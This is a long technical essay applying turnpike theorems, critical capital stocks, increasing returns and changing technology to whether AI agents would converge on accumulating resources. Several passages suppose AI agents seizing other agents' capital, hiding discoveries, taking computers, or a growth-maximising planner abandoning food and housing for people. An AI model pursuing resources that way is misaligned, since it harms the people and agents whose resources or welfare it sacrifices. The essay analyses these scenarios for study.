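Akao and colleagues proved that the critical stock falls continuously as the planner becomes more patient. In the example, it approaches 0.268, the smallest stock that can replace itself, as the discount factor approaches 1. It stays above zero because a very small stock is unproductive however patient the planner is.

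Majumdar and Mitra (1983), in *Dynamic Optimization with a Non-Convex Technology*, found a similar threshold for a planner whose satisfaction is proportional to consumption. For this planner, one can calculate the critical stock directly by comparing two plans: consume everything now, or reinvest everything until the stock reaches the target and then hold it there.

| Discount factor | Range the theorem allows for the critical stock | Critical stock if satisfaction is proportional to consumption | Target stock |
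|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.268 to 0.281 | 0.268 | 1.57 |
| 0.80 | 0.268 to 0.351 | 0.268 | 1.42 |
| 0.60 | 0.268 to 0.537 | 0.306 | 1.17 |

For a reasonably patient planner, the critical stock depends almost entirely on the technology. Suppose a planner has a discount factor of 0.96 and starts with 0.27 units. If it consumes all of the first period's output, it gets 0.27 units once. If it consumes nothing for nine periods, it can then consume about 1.28 units per period forever, which is worth about 22 units today. The second plan is better by a factor of 80, even though the starting stock is barely above the minimum. *Dynamic Optimization with a Nonsmooth, Nonconvex Technology* (Kamihigashi and Roy, 2004) shows that planners of this kind generally either run down toward zero or reach a positive steady state in a finite number of periods.

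In the example, an extra unit of capital adds at most 2.6 units to output, so a planner impatient enough to have a discount factor below 1/2.6, or about 0.385, should run down any stock, however large. A discount factor of at least 0.5 guarantees a positive target. Between these values, whether there is a positive target depends on how the planner values consumption.

Some S-shaped technologies have no critical stock. *A multidimensional, nonconvex model of optimal growth* (Bosi and Ha-Huy, 2023) calls discounting "mild" if β·f′(0) is more than 1, which means that the discounted return on even the first unit of capital exceeds the amount invested. Every starting stock then leads to the same target. The example doesn't meet this condition for any β, because its f′(0) is zero.

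With a discount factor of 0.96, the trap disappears if the planner can instead choose a small-scale activity that turns each unit of capital into 1.1 units but works only for stocks up to 0.3. A planner with 0.01 units should then use the small activity to grow for about 36 periods before switching to the S-shaped one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a planner would still run down a small enough stock, since 0.9 × 1.1 is slightly less than 1. But if satisfaction is proportional to consumption, the stock would have to be less than a trillionth of a unit. From 0.01 units, growing is still worth more than ten times as much as consuming everything at once. So whether small agents are stuck depends a lot on whether they have some slow way to grow, as well as on whether large agents have economies of scale.

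Agents below the critical stock also have an unusual reason to take risks. Suppose a planner has 0.2 units, a discount factor of 0.96 and satisfaction proportional to consumption. Its best safe plan is to consume the 0.15 units that this stock will produce. If it bets the stock on a fair coin toss for double or nothing, winning gives it 0.4 units, which are worth about 28 units of consumption today, so the bet is worth about 14. With constant returns and the same kind of satisfaction, a fair bet gains nothing. A small agent may therefore gamble even when its best *safe* plan is to spend what it has.

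### What survives for patient planners

Returns can also rise and fall several times, instead of once as in the S-shape. For example, production might have economies of scale at the size of a workshop, then again at the sizes of a factory and an industry. *Dynamic Optimization in Non-Convex Models with Irreversible Investment* (Majumdar and Nermuth, 1982) allows any such pattern with finitely many bends. It also allows for capital that the planner cannot turn back into consumption, which seems right for most data centres and power plants.

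They found that optimal paths still never reverse direction. Each path converges either to zero or to one of several "local golden rules", stocks at which the gain is higher than at any slightly larger or smaller stock. Critical levels separate the starting stocks that lead to one golden rule from those that lead to the next. An agent may therefore stop growing at the workshop stage because the factory stage is too far away to be worth the sacrifice, while an otherwise identical agent that started larger builds the factory.

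Majumdar and Nermuth proved that these intermediate stopping points disappear if the discount factor is close enough to 1. Every path then converges to the best golden rule, the steady state with the highest consumption. This requires that every stock below the maximum sustainable one can more than replace itself, f(k) > k, so that no starting stock is trapped. The S-shaped example violates this condition below 0.268, so sufficiently patient planners all converge to the same steady state only if they start with more than that. Those who start with less all run down their stock.

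Kamihigashi and Roy extended the result to technologies with jumps and kinks, and to economies that can grow forever. As the discount factor approaches 1, the long-run stock approaches the smallest stock that gives the highest sustainable consumption. If more capital can always raise sustainable consumption, the stock either grows without limit or settles at an arbitrarily large level. They argue that exceptions are rare, because two or more stocks would have to tie exactly for the highest sustainable consumption, and a small change in the technology would break the tie. Their result also requires that the planner can reach the best stock from any starting stock.

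These theorems don't specify how close to 1 the discount factor must be, and the answer depends on the technology. If a factory takes a century of sacrifice to build, an agent must be very patient for its starting size not to matter.

Majumdar and Nermuth also studied plans with a final date, which are closer to Samuelson's original problem. In their model the planner consumes along the way and must hold at least a certain stock at the end. They proved that raising either the required final stock or the starting stock never lowers investment in any period. Lengthening the horizon doesn't either, if there is no required final stock. These results hold even if technology and tastes change from period to period. They imply that an agent with a longer horizon should always invest at least as much as one with a shorter horizon, which is most of what "accumulation first" requires. They don't amount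 to a turnpike theorem, though, because plans with different targets need not come close together in the middle.

Much less is known about cases with several kinds of capital. Bosi and Ha-Huy studied a planner who buys different capital goods at fixed prices and uses them to make a single output. Each good can raise or lower the productivity of the others. For example, better communications might make every other investment more productive, while industry might damage farming and tourism. The path need not move steadily in one direction, but it either converges to the set of steady states or is unbounded. The only important restriction on preferences is that each extra unit of consumption adds less satisfaction than the one before.

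That is a weak kind of turnpike, since the set may contain many steady states and the theorem doesn't determine which one a given agent approaches. Mamedov, in *A Turnpike Theorem for Continuous-Time Control Systems*, also proved a version in which several stationary points are equally good and the turnpike is the whole set of them. Agents on such a turnpike could hold quite different resources.

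### Growth that keeps accelerating

Now suppose that returns never stop increasing. An agent with capital K produces K^γ per unit of time, where γ is more than 1, and reinvests a fixed share s. Ignoring wear, its capital grows according to

dK/dt = s·K^γ.

The growth rate is s·K^(γ−1), which rises as the agent grows. This economy has no constant growth rate, so it has no von Neumann ray and no supporting prices of the usual kind. With s = 0.2, γ = 1.5 and a starting stock of 1, the solution is K = 1/(1 − 0.1t)². The first doubling takes 2.9 units of time, the second 2.1 and the third 1.5. Infinitely many doublings occur before t = 10, when the solution diverges.

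A second agent that starts with 1.21 units reaches the same point at about 9.1. Its lead looks minor for most of that period:

| Time | Agent that starts with 1 | Agent that starts with 1.21 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 4 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 25 | 84 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 100 | 12,100 | 121 |

With constant returns, the second agent would stay 21 percent ahead forever. With diminishing returns, the first agent would gradually close the percentage gap. Of these cases, only increasing returns turn a small early difference into a large one without the agents interfering with each other.

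Increasing returns also mean that early spending reduces final capital by much more. Suppose the first agent wants as much capital as possible at time 9, and would have 100 units then if it spent nothing. If it spends a tenth of its capital at the start, it ends with only 42. If it waits until time 8 to spend a tenth of its capital, it ends with 81. With constant returns, either decision would reduce its final capital by exactly 10 percent.

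When capital wears out, there is again a critical starting stock. If a tenth of the agent's capital wears out per unit of time, reinvestment exceeds wear only when 0.2·K^1.5 is more than 0.1·K, so the agent shrinks if it starts with less than 0.25 units and grows at an accelerating rate if it starts with more. Reinvesting all output would lower this threshold to 0.01. Kamihigashi and Roy proved that there can also be a critical stock when a planner chooses saving optimally, with the best plan letting smaller stocks shrink to nothing and larger ones grow forever. They assume that total satisfaction over an endless future is finite. This assumption is restrictive if output can explode, and without it there may be no best plan.

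Capital cannot become infinite, so the model must stop applying before time 10, probably because something that the agent cannot make more of becomes scarce. Suppose each agent's capital levels off at 100 units. The agent with the head start reaches that limit at about 8.1 and the other at 9, after which they are the same size. A separate limit for each agent therefore restores start independence in the end, and makes endless increasing returns similar to the S-shaped case. If both agents draw on the same scarce input, the leader reaches 100 units when the other has 27, and could take most of the input that is left.

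A limit can also apply to an economy's growth rate instead of its size. In Paul Romer's 1986 growth model, production has increasing returns because knowledge makes everything else more productive. Romer assumed that knowledge cannot grow faster than some maximum rate, however much people invest in research. Growth can then speed up for a long time without diverging, and a very long plan would spend most of its time growing at close to a constant rate, which is closer to a turnpike than the formula above implies.

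### Lock-in to one technology

When there are several competing technologies, increasing returns can lead to lock-in, where an early lead decides which one everybody uses. The economist Brian Arthur gave the best-known model in 1989. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and each adopts one of two technologies. Half of them naturally prefer the first technology and half prefer the second, but each becomes more attractive as more people use it. Eventually the random order of arrivals puts one technology so far ahead that even people who would otherwise prefer the other choose it, and from then on everyone adopts it. The winner may be the worse technology in the long run.

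Arthur's adopters choose once and don't plan together, so the model does not show that a single optimiser would get stuck with a bad technology. A planner who could see the whole future would take the long-run difference between technologies into account, but a single optimiser can still have good reason to keep the technology it started with.

Suppose there are two goods. Each period, k units of either good become k^1.5 units of the same good, and the planner can convert either good into the other, losing half. The planner starts with three units of good 1 and two of good 2. Because a large stock of one good grows faster than two smaller stocks, the planner does better by specialising immediately. Specialising in good 1 gives 4 units, and specialising in good 2 gives 3.5.

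A planner who wants good 1 at the end will specialise in good 1. With five or more periods of growth, a planner who wants *good 2* should also convert everything to good 1, grow it, and convert back at the end. After five periods this yields about 18,700 units of good 2, compared with 13,500 from specialising in good 2 throughout. With four periods or fewer, converting isn't worthwhile. If the starting stocks were reversed, both planners would specialise in good 2.

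The two planners converge on a common path for most of a long horizon, and an observer could not tell from their stocks which good they want. But the path depends on where they started, whereas in the constant-returns economies the technology alone determines the best mix. To predict which resources such an agent would acquire, an observer should look at what it already has.

### Do AI agents face increasing returns?

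There is a fairly good theoretical case that an economy run by AI would have increasing returns. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, start from the fact that many people or machines can use the same idea at once. Doubling the number of factories and workers should roughly double output, because one could build a copy of everything. If the economy also doubles its investment in research, it gets better ideas, and output more than doubles.

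In today's economy this feedback is weak because the number of human workers doesn't grow with output. If AI systems could do the work, more output would buy more workers. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as A·K^β, where A is the quality of ideas, K is capital (including the AI systems), and β is the return to capital, not a discount factor. Allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, the economy has increasing returns if β plus a term for the productivity of research is more than 1. They use an estimate of 0.32 for that term, based on US data, so β only has to be more than 0.68. If β is 1, doubling all inputs eventually multiplies output by about 2.5.

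They expect such an economy to follow an equation like the accelerating one above until it hits bottlenecks such as land, energy or regulation. They see about an even chance of widespread automation and explosive growth this century, where explosive growth means world output rises by more than 30 percent in a year.

Very fast growth does not require increasing returns, though. In a second model with constant returns and no new ideas, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth could exceed 30 percent a year if an AI system that replaces one worker costs about $15,000 and the economy saves at least a fifth of its output. That model is much closer to von Neumann's, and an agent in it would have no critical stock. Rapid growth alone would therefore not show whether an economy had increasing or constant returns.

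These arguments concern whole economies and may not apply to a single agent or firm. Romer's model has increasing returns for society but not for any one firm, because each firm's discoveries spread and raise everyone's productivity. A firm that doubled its own knowledge while other firms' knowledge stayed the same would get diminishing returns. If algorithms spread in the same way, a small AI agent could use ideas that others developed, and its starting size would matter less.

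An agent that kept its discoveries secret would be more like a small economy of its own. It could find an improvement once and apply it to every computer it controls, so research would benefit an agent with a million computers more than one with a thousand. But it would also have to find every improvement itself. Whether it had increasing returns overall would depend on how quickly its own research became harder, and the US estimate of 0.32 is a poor guide to that. Large fixed costs, such as building chip factories, also favour large agents, but an agent that can rent computers by the hour avoids many of them.

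Critical stocks probably exist for some activities, like making advanced chips, but not for others, like running existing software for paying customers. The small-scale activity in the S-shaped example shows that one dependable way to grow slowly can be enough to free a patient agent from the trap. The case for a permanent class of small, stagnant AI agents is therefore weaker than the case for increasing returns.

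### The four tests, above and below the critical stock

**Goal independence** holds up fairly well above the critical stock. In the one-good models, the target depends on the technology and the discount factor but not on how the planner values different amounts of consumption. Equally patient agents should therefore build up to the same stock, even if they want entirely different things from their output. The kind of goal still matters, though. In the S-shaped example, an agent that cares only about its final stock would reinvest everything and approach 3.73 units, more than twice what Ramsey's planner would hold. Agents with different goals also follow a common path in the lock-in example, but this is one example, not a theorem. Below the critical stock, goals matter more. One agent might consume everything at once and another might spread its consumption out, while an agent that values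 only its final stock would reinvest everything, though its stock would still shrink.

**Start independence** fails if there is a critical stock. Majumdar and Mitra present this failure as the main contrast with the usual turnpike theorems. Two agents with the same goal and the same patience can end up in different places because one started with 0.26 units and the other with 0.28. In the S-shaped model, all agents that start above the critical stock still approach the same target. With accelerating growth, they no longer share a target, at least until they reach physical limits, and which resources an agent accumulates can depend on which ones it had first.

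Above the critical stock, **accumulation first** holds more strongly than in the original theorem, because it no longer depends on assuming that the agent cares only about the end. The planner in the S-shaped example values consumption in every period and may still do best to consume nothing for nine periods. Accelerating growth makes early restraint even more valuable. However, Ramsey's planner stops accumulating at the target and consumes for the rest of the horizon. Below the critical stock, the test fails completely for agents that value consumption along the way, since they do best to spend their capital without replacing it.

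**Effects on other agents** are outside these models, which contain only one planner. But increasing returns give an agent a reason to care about other agents' stocks that it would not have with constant returns. In the S-shaped example, two agents with 0.2 units of capital each will both run down their stocks, while a single agent with 0.4 units will grow its stock to 1.57. Both agents would be better off if they pooled their capital and shared the proceeds. Either could also seize the other's 0.2 units, which would be worth far more to it than to their owner. An agent just below the critical stock has the most to gain from a small addition, so the agents with the strongest motive to take resources may not be the largest ones.

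## Technology that changes over the agent's horizon

In all the economies described so far, the agent has the same production processes on the last day as on the first. An agent that plans over decades would probably see the fastest-growing mix of goods change several times. How much this weakens the turnpike result depends on whether the agent can foresee the changes and whether they come from outside or from its own research.

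### A turnpike that moves

The two-good economy grows fastest with equal amounts of each good. Suppose that on a certain date its formula changes to

y1 + y2 = 3.3·x1^0.8·x2^0.2.

After the change, the stocks can still double each period, but only if the inputs are 80 percent good 1 and 20 percent good 2. An agent that knows in advance when the technology will change divides its last output before the change 80:20 instead of 50:50. It can divide output in any proportion, so it loses no growth by switching. Agents that ultimately want different goods should all do this.

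In economies where changing the mix takes time, the agent starts adjusting before the technology changes. On the day of the change, it wants to hold whatever stocks will be most useful afterwards. Until then, this goal affects its choices as a preference over final stocks would. In the steel-and-grain economy, the influence of such a preference shrinks by roughly 60 percent with each year of distance, so a change of technology ten years away affects today's mix about a ten-thousandth as much as it will affect the mix on the day it happens. An agent in that economy should look a few years ahead, but it has almost no reason to forecast the technology of the next century.

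If technology keeps changing, there may be no fixed ray to approach. Optimal paths can still approach each other if the planner knows the changes in advance, as McKenzie showed in 1974 and 1976. In the 1976 proofs, McKenzie compared paths whose stocks a planner could reach from one another, and used supporting prices that change from period to period. These results are mainly evidence for start independence. In *A Strong Turnpike Theorem for a Nonstationary von Neumann-Gale Production Model*, Gantz (1980) studied a von Neumann economy with changing technology. In this literature, a theorem is "strong" if the periods away from the turnpike fall only at the two ends of the horizon. Sumit Joshi gave conditions in 1997 under which turnpike theorems hold even when technology is both changing and non-convex.

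### How much change the theorems allow

The theorems allow the growth rate to change a lot, though they restrict other things. If the growth factor in period t is α_t, the floor and the ceiling in Radner's proof both contain the product α_1·α_2·…·α_T, which cancels just as α^T did when the growth factor was constant.

One condition is that the value loss must not fade over time. Suppose that the two goods become easier to substitute, so that holding 90 percent of one good reduces growth in value by 40 percent in the first period, 20 percent in the second, 10 percent in the third and so on. An agent that kept this mix from the second period onwards would lose only about 35 percent in total, however long the horizon. For the planner who wants good 1, the proof rules out only plans that lose more than half, so it would not limit the time spent at 90:10. Panek excludes such cases by assuming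 that the proportional loss at any distance from the turnpike stays above some minimum.

Panek also assumes that, from some date on, the same mix is among the fastest-growing in every period. The shift from 50:50 to 80:20 violates this condition even though an agent that knows about it in advance loses nothing, so the condition is stronger than necessary.

The limit on price changes that the proof in the second section needed is also tight. Between joining the turnpike and the end of the horizon, the value of the turnpike mix must fall by less than the value lost in one period spent beyond the threshold. With the two-good economy's losses, the total fall would have to be less than 2 percent to rule out mixes as lopsided as 60:40, or less than 40 percent to rule out only those as lopsided as 90:10. Since each period's price list can have any scale, the limit applies to changes in relative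 prices. A long, steep fall in the price of computers relative to other goods could easily exceed it.

Another approach is to assume that technology approaches a limit. The fastest-growing mix under the limit technology is then a fixed turnpike. In a 2023 article in *Economics and Business Review*, Panek concedes that the existence of such a limit "may raise some doubts" and is hard to verify. Physics presumably sets some limit, but this turnpike would describe most of an agent's behaviour only if the agent's technology got close to that limit well before the end of its horizon.

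### Surprises and stocks that cannot be converted

An agent that doesn't foresee the shift to 80:20 enters the new period with equal stocks. With one unit of each good, it makes 3.3 units instead of 4, about 18 percent less. It then divides its output 80:20 and goes back to doubling. The agent stays 18 percent smaller than one that foresaw the change, but it follows the same path. If a surprise this large came every period, its growth factor would be 1.65 instead of 2.

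The loss grows if the agent can't correct its mix straight away. If its factories need five periods' notice to change what they make, the loss compounds over that time, and the agent ends up with 38 percent of what it would have had with the right mix.

Durable goods cause a slower version of the same problem. Suppose both goods last forever, neither can become the other, and output adds at most 5 percent a year to the stocks. An agent that begins with equal stocks and makes only good 1 needs about 19 years to reach 80:20. By then it is about 5 percent smaller than an agent that had the right mix all along, a loss of about a year's growth. Foresight reduces the loss but does not eliminate it, because the agent would have to start adjusting before the change and would hold a somewhat wrong mix both before and after.

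An agent that expects technology to change but doesn't know how should hedge. If the best mix of two goods next period is equally likely to be 80:20 or 20:80, holding equal stocks gives a growth factor of 1.65 either way. Betting on one mix gives 2 if the bet is right and 0.87 if it is wrong, an average of 1.44. A resource that the agent could convert into either good at the last moment would guarantee a factor of 2, so the agent could give up as much as 18 percent of its stock to hold everything in that form. This is a reason for an agent to accumulate money and general-purpose computers instead of specialised machines, whatever its final goal.

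But with risk, the agent's goal also affects which mix it should hold. Suppose the chance of 80:20 is three in four. An agent that wants as much as possible on average should hold 70 percent of its stock in good 1. If its satisfaction rises with the logarithm of the final amount, it should hold 65 percent. An agent that can reach a fixed target only if its stock doubles should bet on the more likely outcome and hold 80 percent. These differences are modest. Differences in forecasts could matter more, because two agents with the same goal but opposite expectations would hold opposite mixes.

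### When it pays to wait

Progress can also make it a mistake to buy things early. In 1999 Chris Gottbrath and colleagues, astronomers at the University of Arizona, made this point in a half-joking paper called *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. Suppose a fixed budget buys twice as much computing power every 18 months, and a calculation would take W years on a machine bought today. If the researchers wait s years before buying, they finish after

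s + W/2^(s/1.5)

years. Waiting helps whenever W is more than about 2.2 years, or 26 months. For a calculation that would take ten years on today's machine, the best plan is to do nothing for 3.3 years, buy a computer, and finish 2.2 years later.

Andrew Kennedy made a similar "wait calculation" for interstellar travel in 2006, using a trip to Barnard's Star as the example. Later, faster ships may overtake travellers who leave too early. If attainable speed grows by 2 percent a year, the best time to start a journey that would take 1,000 years today is about 151 years from now. The trip then takes about 50 years, and the travellers arrive roughly 800 years before anyone who left immediately. An agent that wanted distant matter as soon as possible might therefore have good reason to wait a long time before launching the self-replicating probes that Bostrom argues it would send. It might still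 send a few slow probes early if they took few resources, in case progress stopped.

In both examples, the early purchase produces nothing useful until the end. If a machine earns money in the meantime, buying it now beats waiting when its earnings exceed the combined total of its fall in price, its wear, and the return on the next best investment. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) puts the doubling time of AI chips' computing power per dollar at about two years, so a given amount of power becomes about 29 percent cheaper each year. By contrast, *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that, once AI can do human work, a server that replaces over a hundred workers would pay for itself in about a week. An agent should buy computers now if it has work like that for them, but grow by other means and buy them late if it needs them only for one enormous calculation at the end.

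The arguments for waiting therefore mostly count against stockpiling particular goods. They don't undermine early growth, and they give an agent another reason to delay spending on its goal. Ramsey's planner is an exception. It has less reason to make sacrifices now if progress will make it rich later however much it saves, but it may have more reason to do so if progress instead raises the return on capital.

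Waiting also depends on someone else making the progress. The astronomers could do nothing for three years because the chip industry would keep improving computers without them. Bostrom's singleton has no such industry outside its control, so it would have to do the research itself.

### Research as one more investment

In most models of changing technology, technology improves without any investment by the agent. In Panek's 2023 model, the agent uses part of its output in each period to improve technology, and only the rest goes into production. More investment never leads to worse technology, and stopping investment leaves technology as it is. Panek proved that if the best path reaches the turnpike of the limit technology, it stays there until the end, except possibly in the last period. Once on the turnpike, the agent can already grow as fast as any technology allows, so more research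 would waste output. Panek names the omission of capital depreciation as a weakness of the model. If an agent had to keep investing to preserve what it knew, it would still have to use output for research on the turnpike.

An example shows how valuable this kind of knowledge can be. Suppose an agent's stock doubles every period, and a research project would permanently raise the growth factor from 2 to 2.2. If the project uses up half the agent's stock, within 8 periods the agent will have more than it would have had without the project. If the project uses up 90 percent, this takes 25 periods. An agent with a long enough horizon should therefore give up nearly everything it owns for a lasting improvement in growth, whichever goods it wants.

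The agent should still build up its stock before doing the research. If the project uses a fixed 1,000 units and the agent starts with one, the best time is after 13 periods, when the agent has 8,192 units and the project takes about 12 percent of them. Starting earlier would use up too much of the stock, and starting later would forgo periods of faster growth. An agent that starts with two units should do the same things one period sooner.

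Research that serves only the final goal should come later still. A way to get twice as many paperclips from each unit of steel is worth the same whenever the agent finds it, as long as it does so before making the paperclips. If the research takes a fixed amount of resources, that amount is a smaller share of the agent's stock near the end, when the stock is larger. So agents with different goals should do the same research for most of the horizon, too. But if some research takes decades regardless of the resources put into it, an agent would have to start it early, and an observer might then be able to infer the agent's goal.

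Knowledge about how to grow is thus a good candidate for a convergent resource, and it suits a long horizon better than any particular physical stock, which may become obsolete. But knowledge doesn't replace physical stock, because research uses people, computers and laboratories. An Open Philanthropy report on explosive growth notes that the number of researchers has grown exponentially for about 80 years, while income per person has grown only at a constant rate. The usual explanation is that ideas get harder to find. Suppose that each further 10 percent improvement in the growth factor takes ten times as many resources as the one before. The agent should still make each improvement, but only once its stock is about ten times what the improvement requires. Knowledge and physical stock then increase together, much as two goods do on a turnpike.

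Software might let an agent build up knowledge even further ahead of physical capital. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the argument that once AI systems can do AI research, they could solve the remaining obstacles to automating everything else. Forethought expects physical production to take off later and more slowly than AI research, partly because AI is improving faster than robotics. An agent would then have reason to spend heavily on computers and research before it built many factories. Its progress would depend on how soon a shortage of hardware held it back, which nobody knows yet.

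### An estimate for a fully automated economy

Damon Binder's four-part series *The AI Industrial Explosion* is the most detailed attempt to calculate an actual turnpike. It starts from an economy in which AI and robots can do all human work.

The first part freezes every other aspect of technology. Binder uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 398 sectors buys from the others, together with data on equipment and how fast it wears out. Let x list the output of each sector. If nobody consumes anything and all sectors grow at the same rate λ, then

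x = Ax + Dx + λKx,

where A gives the materials that each sector uses up, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and K the equipment needed per unit of yearly output. The solution in which every sector has positive output gives the von Neumann growth rate and the von Neumann ray. The next table shows how *The AI Industrial Explosion* arrives at its estimate. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above. The rates are per year and compound continuously, so a rate of 0.69 means doubling every year.

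| Assumption added | Factories run as they do now | Round-the-clock staffing | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Building and delivery take time | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| A Ramsey planner consumes part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

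Binder thinks an automated economy would run somewhere between the last two columns, doubling in nine to fourteen months if none of its output were consumed. The cost of replacing workers makes little difference, because robots and data centres make up only about 2 percent of output on the ray. Machinery rises from 1 percent of the economy to 17 percent, and construction from 5 percent to 20. Using different methods, *The Industrial Explosion* tentatively estimates that self-replicating robots built with current physical technology would double in number in about a year.

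Today's economy is far from that mix. In the second part, Binder therefore calculates the fastest transition, using 71 broader sectors and keeping consumption at its present level. Energy is the slowest of the essential sectors to expand, so its output is a useful measure of progress:

| Energy output compared with today | Years, if labour is free | Years, if robots and computers cost money | Years, with those costs and round-the-clock staffing |
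|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

Construction delays of about half a year would delay the fastest first doubling to around four years. Tearing down existing buildings and machines for their parts would save only a few months, even on generous assumptions. The problem of unconvertible stocks applies here to a whole country, because much of the surplus capital is housing, which is of little use for building factories, and people are using most of the rest.

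Binder cites the turnpike theorem here to argue that it hardly matters whether the planner wants electricity or shoes. But the calculation doesn't test this, because its planner already aims for the turnpike: its goal is to end with the largest possible economy in the fastest-growing mix. A test would have one planner maximise electricity and another maximise shoes, and measure how many years their plans agreed. Since the whole transition takes only a few doublings, it isn't obvious how long that would be.

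The third part lets production methods change, though only to ones that exist or that US industry used in the past. Binder's central estimate of the growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling every four to eight months. Some of the gain comes from no longer building offices and other things that only human workers need. More comes from choosing methods that suit fast growth. When the economy doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years is a negligible part of the capital stock for almost all its life, so cheap machines that wear out sooner are a better choice. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, covers this preference for disposable infrastructure.

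Old production methods also help growth, because they used more labour and less capital, and robots make labour cheap. If labour is assumed to be free, the von Neumann growth rate of US industry has more than halved since 1947. Seventy years of progress made human workers more productive, but it also slowed the rate at which machines can reproduce themselves. The historical direction of progress is therefore a poor guide to how a growth-maximising agent would direct its research.

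Delays matter more as growth speeds up. If each unit of capital makes *a* units of new capital per year, and new capital takes τ years to become productive, the growth rate λ satisfies λ = *a*·e^(−λτ). With a delay of half a year, doubling *a* from 1 to 2 increases the growth rate only from 0.70 to 1.13 per year.

The fourth part considers advanced technology, but only for energy. An economy that runs on solar panels can't grow faster than the panels can produce the energy needed to make more panels. Today's utility-scale panels take about a year to produce that much energy. *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes a design for a minimal solar power system, with storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission, that would take about ten days. Its parts need to last only one year instead of twenty-five. After allowing for the factories that make the system and for delays in construction and transport,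 the shortest doubling time is between about ten days and a month. This limit applies only to the energy supply, and the economy as a whole might grow more slowly. Binder suggests that robots and chips, with their long supply chains, might be harder to speed up.

Each part of the series after the first therefore changes which resources an agent should accumulate, or how soon it could have them. For example, the durable power plants in the first part are the wrong thing to build in the fourth. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, accepts that the assumption of frozen technology would fail within a few doublings, because by then AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones and would invent better methods. But the transition in the second part also takes a few doublings, so the economy might reach the first part's turnpike just as that turnpike became obsolete, and follow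 a moving path instead.

All these figures also depend on full automation. Grilo (2026) objects in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems right, but the possibility matters more for the analogy with instrumental convergence, because it means that reinvestment could bring an AI agent far higher returns than it brings anyone today.

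### The four tests when technology changes

Goal independence holds up well under foreseen changes in technology, as long as different stocks remain hard to substitute for each other. Agents with different goals should then follow the same moving path and do mostly the same research. An observer who knew only today's technology could predict that an agent would accumulate whatever grows fastest, but couldn't name the goods more than a few years ahead. Unforeseen changes weaken the test somewhat, because an agent's attitude to risk and its beliefs about the future both affect what it holds.

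McKenzie's theorems support start independence in a changing economy, but convergence takes time, and technology may change again before it is complete. If the best mix changes every few years and stocks take decades to convert, an agent's holdings will always partly reflect what it started with. Small agents are also at a disadvantage in research because they acquire enough resources for each project later than large agents do. In the example where research requires a fixed amount of resources, the delay is constant, and both agents eventually grow at the same rate. Copying other agents' discoveries would shorten the delay.

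When technology improves, the result of the third test (accumulation first) depends on what counts as accumulation. An agent that expects better technology should often delay buying specialised equipment, and may do best to launch nothing into space for a century, but it should use that time to grow and improve its methods. Expected progress also gives an agent that cares only about the end of its horizon a stronger reason to delay its final spending.

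Seeking knowledge harms others less than seeking land or steel, since one agent can learn something without another forgetting it. An agent might still keep its discoveries secret, or take the computers it needs for research. Binder's transition model is more worrying, because the planner maintains present living standards only because Binder requires it to. Without that requirement, Binder notes, the planner would stop producing essential goods and services, since feeding and housing people does nothing for the growth of an economy that no longer needs workers.

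## Trade, borrowing and resources from outside

Von Neumann's model assumes that the planner has nobody outside the economy to trade with or borrow from, and that natural resources never run short. Kurz and Salvadori (2004), in *Von Neumann, the Classical Economists and Arrow–Debreu*, point out that production in the model does use natural resources, contrary to what readers often assume, but that these resources are free because there is always more. Kurz and Salvadori compare this with an 1814 letter in which the economist David Ricardo wrote that profits would never fall if each increase in capital let people "tack a piece of fresh fertile land to our Island".

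An AI agent could buy many things from the start, and its growth would eventually be limited by resources that nobody can make more of, so it would probably not be in either situation. Trade tends to make agents with different goals behave more alike than the turnpike theorem implies, while scarcity makes their growth more likely to leave less for others.

### Buying instead of making

In the closed steel-and-grain economy, planners with long horizons should hold two units of steel per unit of grain. Suppose an agent in that economy gains access to an outside market where steel costs 10 percent more than grain. At those prices, making steel multiplies the value of the inputs by 2.04, while making grain multiplies it by 1.92. If the agent is too small to affect prices, it should make only steel and buy all its grain. It should hold four units of steel per unit of grain, because steelmaking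 uses them up in that proportion. If grain cost 10 percent more than steel, the agent should make only grain and hold 0.67 units of steel per unit of grain.

The agent's final goal affects none of this, because on the last day it can sell everything and buy whatever it wants. In the closed economy, the goal starts to influence the mix of stocks several years before the end, but an agent that can trade freely has no reason to adjust its mix before the final sale. Until then it needs purchasing power, so the best mix of goods is whichever earns the most at current prices.

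Trading usually costs something, which makes the agent's own mix of resources matter again. Oskar Morgenstern and Gerald Thompson added foreign trade to von Neumann's model in 1976, and *A Nonlinear Open von Neumann Model and Its Application* (Csernatony, Ligeti and Medvegyev, 1984) presents a version for economic planning in Hungary. In these models, a good's export price sets a lower limit on its domestic price, and its import price sets an upper limit. The economy exports the good only when the domestic price is at the lower limit, imports it only when the price is at the upper limit, and doesn't trade it when the price is in between.

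Suppose that in the two-good economy, where one unit of each good makes four units in total, outsiders charge 1.25 units of one good for a unit of the other. An agent with equal stocks of both goods has no reason to trade. An agent whose stock is 90 percent good 1 can sell some of it before production and multiply the value of its stock by 1.83, instead of 1.2 without trade. The value loss falls from 40 percent to about 8 percent, and the maximum number of periods that Radner's proof allows at that mix rises from 1 to 7. Cheaper trade therefore makes the turnpike theorem less restrictive about what an agent holds.

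### Fisher's separation theorem

Lending and borrowing are also trades, between one date and another. In *The Theory of Interest*, Fisher (1930) considered a landowner who can farm a piece of land, plant a forest on it or dig a mine, and calculated what each use is worth today at an interest rate of 5 percent. The last column shows the same calculation at 4 percent.

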